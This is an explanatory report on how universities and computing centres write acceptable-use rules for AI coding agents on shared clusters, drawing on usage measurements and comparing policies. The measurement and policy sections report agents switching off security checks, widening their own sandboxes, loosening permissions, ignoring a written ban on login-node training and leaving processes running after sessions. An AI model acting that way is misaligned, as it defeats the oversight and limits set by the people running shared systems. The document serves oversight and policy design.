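# Acceptable-use policies for AI agents at universities and computing centres

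## Shared computers, AI agents and the rules written for people

An acceptable-use policy is the set of rules a person accepts in return for an account on a shared computer or network. Universities and research computing centres wrote theirs for human users, and most of the text deals with passwords, fair use of the machine and who is responsible for damage. During 2026, many of these institutions added rules for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools to reach a goal, and it can execute commands, change files or use online services. It works under a person's account with that person's rights, so rules written for a human at the keyboard now have to cover it.

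### How people use a cluster

Many of the new rules concern clusters, which are groups of linked computers, called nodes, that a computing centre runs and researchers share. Work on these machines is usually called high-performance computing (HPC). Researchers usually get access through a project. LUMI (2026), a European supercomputer hosted by the Finnish centre CSC, allocates its resources to projects, each led by a researcher called the principal investigator (PI), who decides who may join. A project's share of computing time is its allocation, which can cost money. Under the University of Maine's *HPC Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), the PI pays for the processor-hours that members' jobs reserve. Under NERSC's *Account Policies*, staff at this US Department of Energy centre vet each applicant, and the PI then approves them before the new user sets a password and a second login factor.

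The user then connects over the network, usually with the remote-login program SSH, to a login node, a shared machine for editing files, compiling small programs and submitting work. Case Western Reserve University, in its good-conduct page for cluster users, explains that it wants heavy work done elsewhere because its login nodes serve dozens of people at a time.

To use a compute node, the user writes a job script, a short text file that states how many processors and how much memory the work needs, how long it will run, and which project's account to charge. The user submits the script to a scheduler, often a program called Slurm, which queues the job and assigns it to compute nodes when they become free. This may be in the middle of the night, when nobody is watching.

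All the nodes read from and write to a shared file system. At Case Western, opening or closing any file involves a metadata service that keeps track of everyone's files. A program that opens and closes files in a tight loop can overload that service and slow down other users. Members of a project often share storage as well. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents*, a user guide from the University of Southern California's computing centre, gives deleting the wrong directory as an example of a single command that affects far more than the person who started it.

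### What an agent does

A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent adds a harness, a program such as Claude Code or Codex that connects the model to its tools. The harness sends the model the user's goal and some files. The model returns a request, for example to run a command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the user stops it. A harness can also show an approval prompt, which pauses the work until the user allows or refuses an action. The model usually runs on a company's servers.

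NERSC's guidance on AI coding tools uses the example of a Python job that prepares data on four graphics processors (GPUs), with a time limit of ten minutes. If a job like this failed and the user asked an agent to get it working, the agent might read the log and the scheduler's record and find that the job ran out of time. It might then raise the limit to twenty minutes, resubmit the job, monitor it, find the same failure and double the limit again. This saves the user a morning's work if the program is merely slow, but if the program hangs, no limit will be long enough. Runs of ten, twenty, forty and eighty minutes on four GPUs use ten GPU-hours of the project's allocation, and the loop has no natural end. A person could make the same mistake, but would probably suspect a different problem by around the third attempt.

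This is an autonomous workflow under the University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows*, which defines the term as an agent acting repeatedly, without a person approving each action, until it meets a goal. The policy's examples include changing a job's resource request and resubmitting it. The definition depends on what the software can do, so a language model that only answers questions on a compute node is an ordinary workload, but it becomes an agent once it can execute commands.

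Users do not always know where their agent is running. *AI Agents on HPC*, the help page for Aalto University's Triton cluster in Finland, covers four common arrangements. In two of them, the agent runs on the researcher's own computer, as an editor extension or a command-line program, and nothing runs on the cluster. In the third, the user logs in to the cluster and starts the agent there. In the fourth, which is easy to miss, the user connects an editor on a laptop to the cluster over SSH, and the editor's extensions, including the agent, then run on the login node. Purdue University's research computing centre supports a fifth arrangement, mentioned in its *Agentic AI at RCAC*, in which the agent program stays on the laptop but runs commands on the cluster over SSH. Wherever the agent program runs, its commands on the cluster run under the user's identity. NERSC warns its users that a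 coding agent has the same permissions they do.

Coding agents of this sort are the main concern of computing centres. University IT offices also have to deal with browser agents, which operate a web browser much as a person would. The University of Kansas's *AI Agents* describes tools that read the screen, click buttons and fill in forms. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* lists Comet and Atlas among the products, and recounts demonstrations in which such tools logged in to Canvas, a system for running courses, and took quizzes. Personal agent platforms such as OpenClaw go further by running an agent continuously, with access to a person's files, mail and accounts. The University of Helsinki (2026) treats these platforms as a class because OpenClaw is open source and may reappear under another name.

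A policy writer has to define "agent" because people use the word loosely. The University of Central Florida (UCF) points out that companies also apply it to chatbots with preset instructions and to automated processes whose steps someone set in advance, neither of which works out its own way to reach a goal. A rule that covers both will annoy many people and improve safety little.

### The ordinary policy and the person it assumes

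Case Western Reserve University's *Acceptable Use Policy for High Performance Computing (HPC) Cluster* is a fair example of the policies institutions had before AI agents arrived. It took effect on 7 October 2024 and does not mention agents. Users must keep their passphrases confidential, may not share accounts or login credentials, and "are responsible for all activities conducted under their account." They may not run jobs on login nodes or put excessive strain on the system. Staff may log what users do, and users who violate the policy can lose access to the cluster. Using the cluster counts as accepting these terms.

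The ban on sharing accounts and the rule on responsibility support each other. UAF RCS, the research computing service of the University of Alaska Fairbanks, states that because nobody may share an account, each user is solely responsible for all actions from within it. This reasoning holds if the owner typed every command that comes from the account or wrote the script that issued it. An owner can read a script before running it to see what it will do, but an agent chooses its commands after the owner has started it.

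The definitions assume that a person issues the commands. Maine defines a user as "a person with a login", and TACC, the Texas Advanced Computing Center, as "any individual granted access" to its resources. NERSC allows one individual per username and considers it sharing when someone other than the registered owner authenticates. Under that wording, an agent running in a session the owner opened does not count as sharing, because the agent is not a person and has not logged in. Maine may make an exception for a service account, which belongs to no individual, if the PI first consults an administrator.

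Other institutions extend responsibility beyond the person using the computer. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of ACCESS, a US programme that allocates time on research computers, requires principal investigators to vet everyone they add to a project and ensure that those people follow the rules. The customer agreement of the cloud provider AWS makes the customer responsible for all activities under the account, regardless of who or what carried them out and whether or not the customer authorised them, except to the extent that AWS's own breach caused them.

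Case Western's phrase "all activities" is nearly as broad, so a centre can extend its old rule to agents without rewording it. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* does roughly this, applying its existing expectations of users to any agent acting for them. The older policies establish who is responsible for a command, but not how closely that person must supervise a program that chooses its own commands.

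### Why the kind of document matters

Institutions have put their rules for AI agents in documents that vary widely in how binding they are. Case Western's good-conduct page describes agents as "no longer appropriate to use on login nodes", but its binding policy has no such rule. Staff can change a web page in an afternoon, which helps when the tools change every month. But if a user ignored the page, the university would probably need to show a breach of the policy, such as excessive strain on the system. That case would be weak if the user's agent sat idle most of the day.

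LUMI has both terms of use and an *AI agent guide*. The terms are a contract under Finnish law. LUMI must give at least two weeks' notice before changing them, and can suspend an account without notice if it has a justified reason to suspect a breach. The guide has no notice period, and its maintainers plan to revise it as they see how people use agents. LUMI's announcement of the guide called it "required reading" for users who run agents. But reading the guide doesn't mean agreeing to it, so its authority is strongest where it interprets the terms, as it does with the ban on sharing credentials.

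Purdue's staff may stop an agent that disrupts the system, as they would any other disruptive workload, without first showing that anybody broke a rule. A help page is enough to warn users of this. Suspending a researcher in the middle of a project, however, is a punishment, so it should be based on rules the researcher has accepted.

Informal pages also contradict each other. FASRC, which runs research computing for Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, asks users to limit the number of agents on login nodes. The Kempner Institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster*, a handbook page for researchers on the same system, tells them not to run any there. A user who follows the FASRC page could therefore break the Kempner rule. Caltech's *Policies*, a summary for cluster users, addresses this problem by stating that the official documents are binding and prevail in a conflict, a sentence any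 help page could borrow.

Wharton's *Agentic AI Guidelines*, from the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, propose a way to make rules binding but quick to update. The university would adopt a short binding policy that requires users to follow a separate guideline, which staff could then update without changing the policy. Because users would be bound by a text that can change, the arrangement needs dated versions and some form of notice. NERSC uses a slower process for its general policies, asking users to accept new terms. Those who do not accept may lose their accounts, but the process at least leaves a record of consent.

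A document's title is not a reliable guide to how binding it is. Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, publishes "guidelines" that include a list of explicitly prohibited uses. The *AI Policy* of C3SE, the computing centre at Chalmers in Sweden, adds no restrictions to the existing user agreement and university AI regulations, but it warns of account termination for abuse. CHTC, the high-throughput computing centre at Wisconsin, labels its page a first draft of recommendations. FASRC's page has no such label, and FASRC's *Cluster Computing* index lists it under "policy". Purdue University's *Artificial Intelligence Use (VII.A.5)* (2025) is a formal university policy, with a responsible executive and a revision history, and is separate from the computing centre's etiquette page.

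Three universities responded to OpenClaw with wording of different strength. The University of Alaska lists it as unauthorised on university-owned devices, following a decision by the chief information officers' management team (*Unauthorized Software*). The Chinese University of Hong Kong "reminded" users not to install it on machines connected to the campus network (CUHK, 2026). Colorado State University only "advised" people against using it on university devices or accounts (*Cybersecurity*).

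If a document is binding only because another document makes it so, a sanction requires a breach of both. A disciplinary panel might well interpret some of the borderline cases differently.

| Institution | Kind of document | Does it bind users? | Date, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western Reserve University | Cluster acceptable-use policy | Yes | In force 7 October 2024 |
| University of Maine | Cluster acceptable-use policy | Yes | In force 16 June 2025 |
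| TACC | Acceptable-use policy | Yes | — |
| ACCESS | Acceptable-use policy | Yes | — |
| NERSC | Account policies | Yes | — |
| LUMI | Contract terms | Yes | 10 February 2026 |
| AWS | Contract terms | Yes | — |
| University of Arizona | Cluster policy on agents | Yes | — |
| Purdue University | University policy on AI | Yes | Issued 1 November 2025, revised 10 February 2026 |
| University of Helsinki | University decision | Yes, on centrally managed devices | In force 7 May 2026 |
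| University of Alaska | List of unauthorised software | Yes, on university-owned devices | OpenClaw entry 3 March 2026 |
| C3SE | Short policy page | Through the user agreement | — |
| LUMI | User guide | Through the terms of use | — |
| NERSC | Help page | Through the acceptable-use policy | — |
| Purdue RCAC | Etiquette page | Through the acceptable-use policy | — |
| FASRC | Responsible-use page | Through Harvard's and FASRC's general rules | 8 July 2026 |
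| Case Western Reserve University | Good-conduct page | Through the cluster policy | — |
| Caltech | Summary of policies | Through the official documents | — |
| Fred Hutch | Guidelines with prohibitions | Unclear | — |
| CUHK | Security notice | Unclear | 27 March 2026 |
| Aalto University | Help page | Not by itself | — |
| Kempner Institute | Handbook page | Not by itself | — |
| USC CARC | User guide | Not by itself | — |
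| CHTC | Draft recommendations | Not by itself | — |
| University of Missouri System | Guidelines | Not by itself | — |
| Wharton | Guidelines with draft policy wording | No | — |
| UCF | Advice page | No | — |
| University of Kansas | Advice page | No | — |
| Colorado State University | Security alert | No | — |

Missing dates are a practical problem even for the binding texts. The University of Arizona publishes its policy in full and in a shorter web version, *Agentic AI*, and neither is dated. If the university changed the wording and then had to deal with an incident from before the change, both sides would need to know which text applied when it happened. An institution can avoid this problem by printing an effective date and keeping old versions. Anyone who borrows wording from another institution's page should save a copy and note the month they read it.

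## Finding out what agents already do on the system

A centre writing rules for agents usually doesn't know how many are already on its machines, because agents run under their users' identities and its ordinary records don't distinguish an agent's activity from its user's. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which even the audit trail records an agent's job as the user's own. In *Hello Computer*, a talk from Purdue, Lentner (2026) lists as an open question whether agents and people could one day have separate identities with different access.

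Staff therefore tend to notice agents by their side effects. Koch (2026), in *Research Computing Facilitation*, gives an example from Wisconsin's CHTC, where a user who could not submit jobs named a particular background service and asked staff to check its health. Koch remarks that no user would come up with that suggestion alone, and that it helps when people mention that they used an agent. If they don't mention it, staff have to guess whether an agent was involved.

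### How the Harvard study separated agents from people

The most detailed measurement so far is in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026), which analysed logs from Harvard's FASRC cluster from 7 July to 1 August 2026. In those weeks, 1,611 users submitted 7,088,836 jobs, which used 35.7 million CPU-hours and 724,120 GPU-hours. The scheduler's records covered the whole cluster. To see who was issuing commands, the researchers also monitored the login nodes, taking a full snapshot every five minutes and reading the list of running processes five times a second.

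Every process on a Linux machine has a parent, the process that started it, so an observer can trace a command back to its origin. Zheng and colleagues labelled a process as the agent's if its chain of parents led to a known harness such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, and as human if the chain led to an interactive terminal without passing through a harness. They left out processes that fitted neither description. Someone who runs Claude Code in one window and types commands in another would produce both agent and human processes.

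Users running agents made up 19.5% of those observed. They accounted for 55.8% of jobs, 29.1% of CPU core-hours and 42.7% of GPU-hours. The two groups also behaved differently:

| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per minute (median) | 3.53 | 0.17 |
| Time to resubmit after checking and editing (median) | 16.3 minutes | 30.1 minutes |
| Jobs cancelled | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Jobs finished within one minute | 32.7% | 9.3% |
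| Scheduler queries per submitted job | 3.18 | 1.87 |
| Commands that read or edit files, per 100 jobs | 432.7 | 15.4 |
| Resubmissions with the same memory request after running out of memory | 3% | 40% |
| Age of processes (median) | 7.5 days | 3.6 days |

An agent issued a command about every 17 seconds, compared with about every six minutes for a person. Very short and cancelled jobs use little computing time, but the scheduler has to process each one, and agents then repeatedly check the job's status. Among the heaviest users, agents sent up to 14 times as many queries per job as people did. Agents also searched whole directory trees 7.9 times as often per user, which loads the shared metadata service.

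The file-command figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast between people and agents, because a person can edit a file for an hour after issuing one command, while an agent reads the same file in parts and issues a command for each.

When a job ran out of memory, people resubmitted it with the same memory request 40% of the time, although such a job will usually fail again. Agents almost never did this. But agents forget between sessions, and 57% of the agent users who had failures had at least one that recurred in the same way on a separate occasion, often the next day.

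### What the safety findings count

Zheng and colleagues also looked for risky behaviour. Among those who forced the deletion of files, agent users did so 100.7 times each on average, and people did so 17.8 times. The averages were 8.3 and 4.5 for commands that discard unsaved changes to code, and 40.1 and 3.0 for stopping running processes.

These numbers count commands and do not show that anybody lost anything. An agent that creates temporary files and cleans up afterwards will delete a lot, and agents issue more commands of almost every kind. The monitoring method may also partly explain the figure for stopped processes. The command for stopping a process is built into the usual Linux shell, so when a person types it, no new process starts for a monitor to detect. A harness, however, often passes its commands to a new shell as text that a monitor can read. Only eight people appear in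 that row, which is very few for a cluster of this size. A more worrying finding is that, among deletions that used a variable to name their target, the variable was empty in 3.5% of cases, so the command could have deleted something quite different from what its author intended.

The study found 127 exposed API keys, the secret strings that give a program access to a paid or private service, over a period it describes as three weeks. It does not report how many were exposed by agents and how many by people. Researchers were leaving keys in scripts long before agents arrived, so a centre can use the number as a reason to look for its own exposed keys, but not as a measure of how much agents add to the problem.

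Of the agent users, 77.2% fetched something from outside the cluster, and 13.1% did so more than a hundred times. Most of this material was code and software packages, and only 15.6% of these users ran a web search. Outside material can expose an agent to prompt injection, in which the agent obeys instructions hidden in a file or web page it reads. The study measures how often agents encountered material that could carry such instructions, and it reports no actual attacks. It also gives no comparable rate for people, most of whom probably install packages too. The figures suggest that a rule covering only web browsing would miss most of the exposure.

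Breaches of cluster rules are reported only by category, without counts, so a reader cannot tell whether they happened daily or only a handful of times. Agents ran computations on login nodes, put production work on test nodes, prevented the automatic clean-up of old files, loosened file permissions, and switched off security checks that stood in their way. In one case, an agent started a server that was open to the public internet without a password. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports a specific case from another cluster, where the researchers told an agent in writing not to train models on login nodes but observed it doing so once early in the project.

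People also break these rules. *Unveiling User Behavior on Summit Login Nodes as a User*, by Wilkinson, Maheshwari and Ferreira da Silva, covers a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2020 and 2021, before coding agents existed. It reports that 549 users, 27.9% of the total, ran demanding programs on the login nodes, though most of those runs lasted less than an hour and looked like tests. Two users took half of the login nodes' GPU capacity for about 84 hours by restarting their sessions whenever the limits were about to take effect.

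### Whose jobs the 55.8% includes

In their abstract, Zheng and colleagues attribute 55.8% of jobs to users running agents, but later they attribute the same share to agents, which is a very different claim. If a researcher asks Claude Code to repair a script on Monday and submits a thousand jobs by hand on Tuesday, those jobs come from a user running agents but not from an agent. Zheng and colleagues explain how they labelled processes on the login nodes, but not how they matched jobs in the scheduler's records to those processes.

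Some other figures in the study allow a rough check. The cluster has a test partition, a group of nodes set aside for short trials. It received 1.07% of the jobs that agents submitted and 0.29% of the jobs that people submitted, and the agents' rate was 2.285 times the rate for the whole cluster. The rate for the whole cluster was therefore 1.07 ÷ 2.285, or about 0.47%. If every job came from either an agent or a person, and *p* is the agents' share, then

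1.07*p* + 0.29(1 − *p*) = 0.47

and *p* is about 0.23. Had agents submitted 55.8% of the jobs, their rate would have been only about 1.5 times the cluster's.

So agents themselves probably submitted closer to a quarter of the jobs, and the 55.8% probably includes every job from anyone who ran an agent during those weeks. The estimate is crude, since some jobs come from web portals or timed scripts and may fit neither label. The same problem affects the shares of computing time. A three-day training run that a person planned and launched may count towards the 42.7% of GPU-hours because that person also uses Codex. A policy that quotes these figures should attribute them to users who run agents.

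Job arrays add another uncertainty, because one submission can expand into thousands of jobs. Zheng and colleagues use "job submissions" and "submitted jobs" interchangeably for the 55.8%, so it is unclear which they counted. If they counted individual jobs, a few people with very large arrays could change the figure a lot.

### Were these people heavy users already?

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that agent users and other users are different populations, and that this may explain some of the differences. It could explain a large share of them, because a minority of users submits most of the jobs on a cluster even without agents. On the Oak Ridge machine, Wilkinson and colleagues found that 29 users, about 1.4% of the total, had submitted more than half of all jobs and used more than 82% of the computing time. People who submit many jobs also have the most to gain from a tool that does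 it for them, so they would be among the first to adopt one.

Research on productivity shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial by the company, which makes Claude Code. Social scientists who had already chosen to use coding agents produced more research than those who had not. But when Anthropic gave access to 400 randomly chosen researchers who were not yet users, they started 14% more empirical projects than a control group over six months and did not submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to produce a paper, but some of the gap between adopters and non-adopters probably existed before the adopters started using agents.

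Harvard could get closer to an answer by comparing the same users before and after they first ran an agent. Most centres have scheduler records that go back far enough to do this. The comparison would still be imperfect, because people may start using an agent just as a busy project begins.

A process's age includes the time its harness sits in an open session waiting for the user, so a median of 7.5 days does not mean that agents worked for a week without a break. Some old processes are also left over from closed sessions. ExCL (2026), a computing laboratory at Oak Ridge, warns that Claude tends to start sub-agents and long-running jobs that can persist after the user closes the program. If the ages come from the periodic snapshots, they are also biased towards long-lived processes, because a snapshot every five minutes will usually miss a two-minute session.

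### Agents that the monitor missed

The process monitor covered only the login nodes. By late August the Kempner Institute was telling researchers on the same cluster to start an interactive session on a compute node before running an agent. An agent run that way has no harness on the login node, so its user appears not to use agents. The sample may therefore over-represent people who hadn't read or didn't follow that advice, which matters most for the findings on rule-breaking.

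Agents running on laptops are even harder to see. MIT CSAIL's *Agentic Coding Best Practices* calls running the agent on a laptop the right answer in almost every case, and RCAC's *Using AI Agents* recommends a similar set-up for a Purdue cluster. Harvard's method would probably classify such an agent's commands as neither human nor agent and discard them. NERSC's help page *Claude Code*, by contrast, says that only versions of the program that run on NERSC's Perlmutter system are appropriate for work there. This puts more load on the machine but lets staff see the process.

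A monitor that works from a list of known harnesses also misses unlisted ones. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, publishes a breakdown of the agent traffic it receives through its own software library. The library recognises registered harnesses by settings they leave in their environment. In June 2026, 37.7% of agent requests came from harnesses with no registered name, down from 59.8% in May. Harvard's rule would classify an unlisted harness started from a terminal as a person.

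These errors put some agents' behaviour in the human column, so the true difference between agents and people may be larger than the table shows. But for the reasons above, giving an agent to a particular researcher may well have a smaller effect than the table suggests.

### Figures from other places

No other computing centre appears to have published a comparable breakdown. The closest is *Agentic Ops* (Gilham, Flansburg and colleagues, 2026), a talk that lists patterns staff saw on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 3,800 users. Some processes queried the scheduler's queue ten times a second. Others searched the entire file system, and one login node held 477 copies of a program that lists processes. The talk does not give the number of agent users. It also describes a researcher who accumulated about a billion small files and helped to exhaust the system's fixed supply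 of file records. Gilham and colleagues say the researcher scaled up a workflow without knowing that the number of files mattered, and they do not blame an agent.

Other centres mostly report worries. *YOL-No* (Ross, 2026) lists what CHTC fears on its login nodes, including an agent that submits 10,000 separate jobs because the user asked it to "run at scale", but gives no counts. In May, Peter Clapham of the Wellcome Sanger Institute asked a mailing list how others were covering the risks. Sayed (2026) replied in *HPC meets agentic AI tools, any advice / thoughts?* with a list of precautions, such as keeping a backup of critical data where no agent can reach it.

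Estimates of how many researchers use agents depend heavily on the method. *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* summarises a study by Yang, who looked for traces of Claude Code in the public code of 15,933 scientists and found them for 331 (2.1%) by February 2026. A month later, 20% of the quantitative social scientists in Anthropic's survey said they used coding agents regularly. The groups differ, but a search of public code can only give a minimum because most research code isn't public.

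The survey figure had reached 40% by October. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Harvard's 19.5% from July is probably out of date even for Harvard. It may also have been high for its time, because FASRC had been teaching its users to work with Codex and Claude Code (Joshi and Weeks, *Leveraging GenAI Tools on FASRC Clusters*, slides, 2026).

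### What a centre can learn without a monitor

Any centre with a scheduler can find out which accounts submit the most jobs, cancel the most, or resubmit within minutes at three in the morning. That is enough to identify who is causing the load, and often to start a helpful conversation with the user. It doesn't show whether an agent was involved, because a short script in a loop produces the same pattern.

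Process lists from the login nodes also give a minimum count of agent users, and they are easy to collect. Wilkinson and colleagues gathered their two years of data with an hourly script run from an ordinary user account. A centre could do the same and search the lists for the names of common agent harnesses. Hourly samples will miss most individual commands, but they will catch a harness that stays open all day.

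The shared file system also contains evidence of agent use. Claude Code saves its conversations in the user's home directory, as the Kempner Institute explains, and that directory is the same on every node. The folder's date would roughly show when someone began using the program, even if they only ran it inside jobs. Staff should not need to read the conversations, and a centre ought to tell its users before checking even the dates.

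The only practical way to find out about agents on laptops is to ask users. One question in the annual user survey and another on the support form would be enough. Slurm also lets a job carry a free-text comment, so a centre could ask users to have their agents label the jobs they submit. Some people will forget and a few will prefer not to say, so the result is again a minimum. A centre that has done all of this will know roughly how many of its users run agents and which accounts strain the system, but not how much lower the strain would be without agents.

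### Whether agents need rules of their own

Zheng and colleagues argue that neither banning agents nor treating them like human users will last. They say a ban would give up the benefits of agents and be hard to enforce, because agents use the same shell, file system and scheduler as people. If centres treat agents as ordinary users, they expect the inefficiencies and risks to grow as more people adopt them. They want clusters to treat agents as "first-class principals", which the system can recognise and which have their own interfaces and policies. They also want agents to take the costs of shared resources and the site's rules into account.

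The case against banning agents altogether is strong, since a centre cannot see what runs on a laptop, but it is weaker for a ban in a particular place. The Harvard monitor detected agent harnesses on login nodes, and at MIT CSAIL a script kills agent processes on the node where users submit jobs.

The case against equal treatment is more doubtful. Much of what the study measured is load, and limiting scheduler queries would reduce the load from both agents and badly written scripts. Lentner takes roughly this position, arguing that agents speed up potential errors without making them larger, and that centres should strengthen their existing protections. Koch says CHTC had all of these problems before, though agents have made them faster or bigger.

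Zheng and colleagues reasonably argue that limits on file operations are hard to set. An agent starts a new process for each command, so a limit per process does nothing, and a limit per account that is low enough to stop a flood of requests may also slow down a legitimate parallel job. A low limit per account would work for scheduler queries, because nobody needs to check the queue ten times a second. A centre can set that limit for everybody now, without waiting for a way to tell agents and people apart.

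## Deciding how much an agent may do on a cluster without approval

A centre that limits scheduler queries for everyone still has to decide how many steps an agent may take before a person checks its work. Some centres allow almost none, and at least one lets an agent work overnight unchecked.

### The rules from strictest to most permissive

Fred Hutch's guidelines prohibit any AI tool on the cluster that sends prompts, data or usage statistics to an outside server. This excludes most agents, including Claude Code and Codex as they normally run. Models that run entirely on internal systems are acceptable, but the centre wants AI to write a workflow script, in a language such as Nextflow, rather than submit or manage jobs itself. A person then reviews the workflow before it uses shared resources, and the researcher has a script that others can rerun.

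The University of Arizona allows agents to run commands that the user approves but prohibits autonomous workflows, because agents may behave unpredictably, get around safeguards, or do things that are hard to observe or to reconstruct afterwards.

CHTC's draft recommendations call for using agents as "guided assistants". Agents may help prepare and troubleshoot jobs, but users should review commands before they run and should not leave an agent unattended for long periods. The advice is meant to protect the machine where users submit jobs, which can fill up with forgotten background services and loops that check the queue.

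Aalto University and LUMI give nearly the same advice, because LUMI adapted its guide from Aalto's page. Both advise users to monitor their agents actively and preferably run only one. They also warn against relying on long unsupervised sessions, mainly because staff may kill agent processes when a login node becomes unstable, and the user would lose work. LUMI adds that it may enforce stricter rules if system stability requires them.

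At USC CARC, the centre's own settings make the agent ask the user before it submits a job.

Purdue describes its stance as "proactive engagement, not prohibition". Researchers there already use agents, so the centre supplies the agents with accurate information about its clusters and teaches users to check the results. Purdue RCAC's *Best Practices & Limitations* separates research from operations. Mistakes in analysis code usually do little harm and show up quickly, so users can let an agent iterate. Deleting data, cancelling jobs or changing permissions can do lasting damage, so users should review every command.

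This distinction is sensible, but submitting jobs falls on both sides of it. The same page tells users not to let an agent submit jobs unattended, because a loop that resubmits a failing GPU job can use up an allocation in hours. In his Purdue talk, however, Lentner demonstrates an "autonomous" run in which the agent submits a job, monitors it for eleven minutes and analyses the output. The user was waiting for the result, so this may count as attended, but the page does not explain what counts as unattended.

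NERSC accepts subagents, helpers to which the main agent delegates narrow tasks such as reading a long error trace. It also warns of approval fatigue, in which users who have to approve too many routine actions stop paying attention to the prompts. NERSC therefore lets users run an agent without approval prompts inside a container, an isolated software environment, if the container has no network access and can read but not change shared data. Yet NERSC begins its page by saying that the goal is not to let a model operate unsupervised.

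The Kempner Institute has the most permissive written rule. It explains how to run an agent unattended in a batch job, using a mode that refuses actions that would normally need approval unless the user has allowed them in advance. An earlier version of the institute's page says this is because a batch job has nobody to answer prompts. Users must not use the mode that skips all checks or let the agent submit "unbounded jobs" without review.

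Some centres do not specify how much an agent may do without approval. Harvard FASRC's *FASRC AI Facilitation* tells users they are free to install the AI tools they need, although the centre's agent rules ask them to monitor sessions actively. Claridge's *Coding Agents at CHPC*, from the University of Utah, lists drafting and executing Slurm submissions among the uses of agents. It says that policy and resource controls have to constrain agents' autonomy, but not how tightly.

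### Arizona's definition, clause by clause

Arizona has the most precise rule, so other institutions are likely to borrow it. It counts a workflow as autonomous if an agent "is permitted to repeatedly take actions" without individual approval and continues until it meets an objective, condition or threshold set by the user. Institutions should understand the consequences of each part of this definition before adopting it.

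The policy first defines agentic AI as any AI-enabled application or model that can execute system actions for a user. A later section on coding assistants treats an assistant as agentic once it has permission to execute commands independently. Claude Code, set to ask before each command, is therefore agentic under the first definition but not the second. This doesn't affect the ban on autonomous workflows, but it could confuse users about which sections apply.

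The definition depends on what the user permits, so switching a harness to an automatic mode may already be a breach, even if the agent then does very little. This helps staff, who can check a setting more easily than they can find out whether somebody approved each of several hundred commands.

The word "repeatedly" causes more trouble. Arizona's list of actions includes executing shell commands, with no exception for those that only read. The Kempner Institute explains that even the manual mode of Claude Code runs read-only commands such as `ls` and `cat` without asking. An agent that looks through ten log files to find an error therefore meets the definition, although it changes nothing. Purdue RCAC avoids this problem by listing read-only commands that users can allow in advance, and encourages them to do so because an agent that checks which accounts exist will not invent one.

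Individual approval means that a user cannot approve a plan and then leave. A standing permission for one type of command presumably doesn't comply either. However, the clause doesn't limit how much a single approval can allow. A user who approves one command that runs a script has met the requirement, even if the script submits 40 jobs. Arizona partly covers this elsewhere by prohibiting unsupervised authority to submit large numbers of jobs.

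Limiting the number of rounds does not exempt a workflow from the ban, because the limit is itself a threshold. FermiLink's *HPC Tutorial*, a guide to research software, describes a "loop" mode that waits for Slurm jobs to finish and runs further iterations until it reaches the goal, with a maximum of ten in the example. This mode matches the prohibited workflow almost exactly. Read literally, the definition of that workflow omits an agent with no stopping point, which is more dangerous. Arizona's examples cover this case, since the first is an agent that modifies code, runs it, evaluates the results and repeats.

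Arizona also states that safeguards found only in prompts or agent instructions do not count as human oversight. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, by Safdar and Saadeldin, supports this rule. Their agent ignored the written ban on training models on login nodes, and they solved the problem with a small program that rejected training commands outside a job. Zheng and colleagues saw agents on the Harvard cluster widen their own sandboxes, the enforced limits on what they can reach. A written instruction is much weaker than either a sandbox or a program that rejects commands.

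Technical safeguards alone do not satisfy Arizona's policy. An agent running in a loop inside NERSC's recommended container would still break the policy, because the container limits the damage the agent can do but nobody approves its individual actions.

The University of Arizona's shorter web version of its policy leaves out both the definition and the rule on prompts. Someone who reads only that page could reasonably think that an instruction file saying "ask before deleting anything" provides the required oversight. The web version is stricter about commands, however, because it bars agents from executing any system command without explicit approval. The full policy requires explicit approval only for commands that affect jobs, data, permissions and the like. Running `ls` without approval therefore breaches the web version but probably not the full policy, and neither text specifies which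 one prevails.

The web version also prohibits the autonomous spawning or operation of subagents. This excludes designs like that of *AutoSFT* (2026), a system for preparing training data, in which a subagent submits a training job, monitors it and collects the results, mainly to keep long logs out of the main agent's working context. Most of this work is clerical. Covering it in the ban makes sense if the concern is that nobody is watching, but the subagent itself adds little risk.

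### Tuning a model overnight

One example shows how much the policies differ. Suppose a researcher asks an agent at ten in the evening to make a model as accurate as possible by morning. The agent edits the training script, submits 40 jobs that each use one GPU for an hour, reads the results, changes the script and submits 40 more. If each round takes 90 minutes, including time in the queue, the agent will finish six rounds by seven in the morning and use 240 GPU-hours.

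Some researchers already let agents run experiments continuously. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's AutoResearch project, in which an agent changes a training script, runs it for perhaps five minutes, and keeps the change only if a single measure of quality improves. The loop continues indefinitely, but the short runs limit how much computing time any one mistake can waste. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) reports more than 500 cycles over more than 30 days of continuous operation.

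Safdar and Saadeldin ran their agent for about ten weeks on a shared Slurm cluster, where it submitted about 150 jobs, ran them one at a time, and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. The imaginary researcher's agent would use a tenth of that in one night.

| Centre | Is the overnight run allowed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fred Hutch | No | It bars outside AI services and wants AI to write workflows, not submit jobs |
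| University of Arizona | No | The agent resubmits jobs on the basis of earlier results without approval |
| Purdue RCAC | Advised against | Agents should not submit jobs unattended |
| CHTC | Advised against | Agents should not run unattended for long periods |
| LUMI | Advised against | Users should monitor agents actively |
| Aalto University | Advised against | Users should monitor agents, and its sample rules tell agents to ask before submitting |
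| FASRC | Advised against | Users should monitor agents actively |
| USC CARC | Not in practice | The supported agent waits for an answer before each submission |
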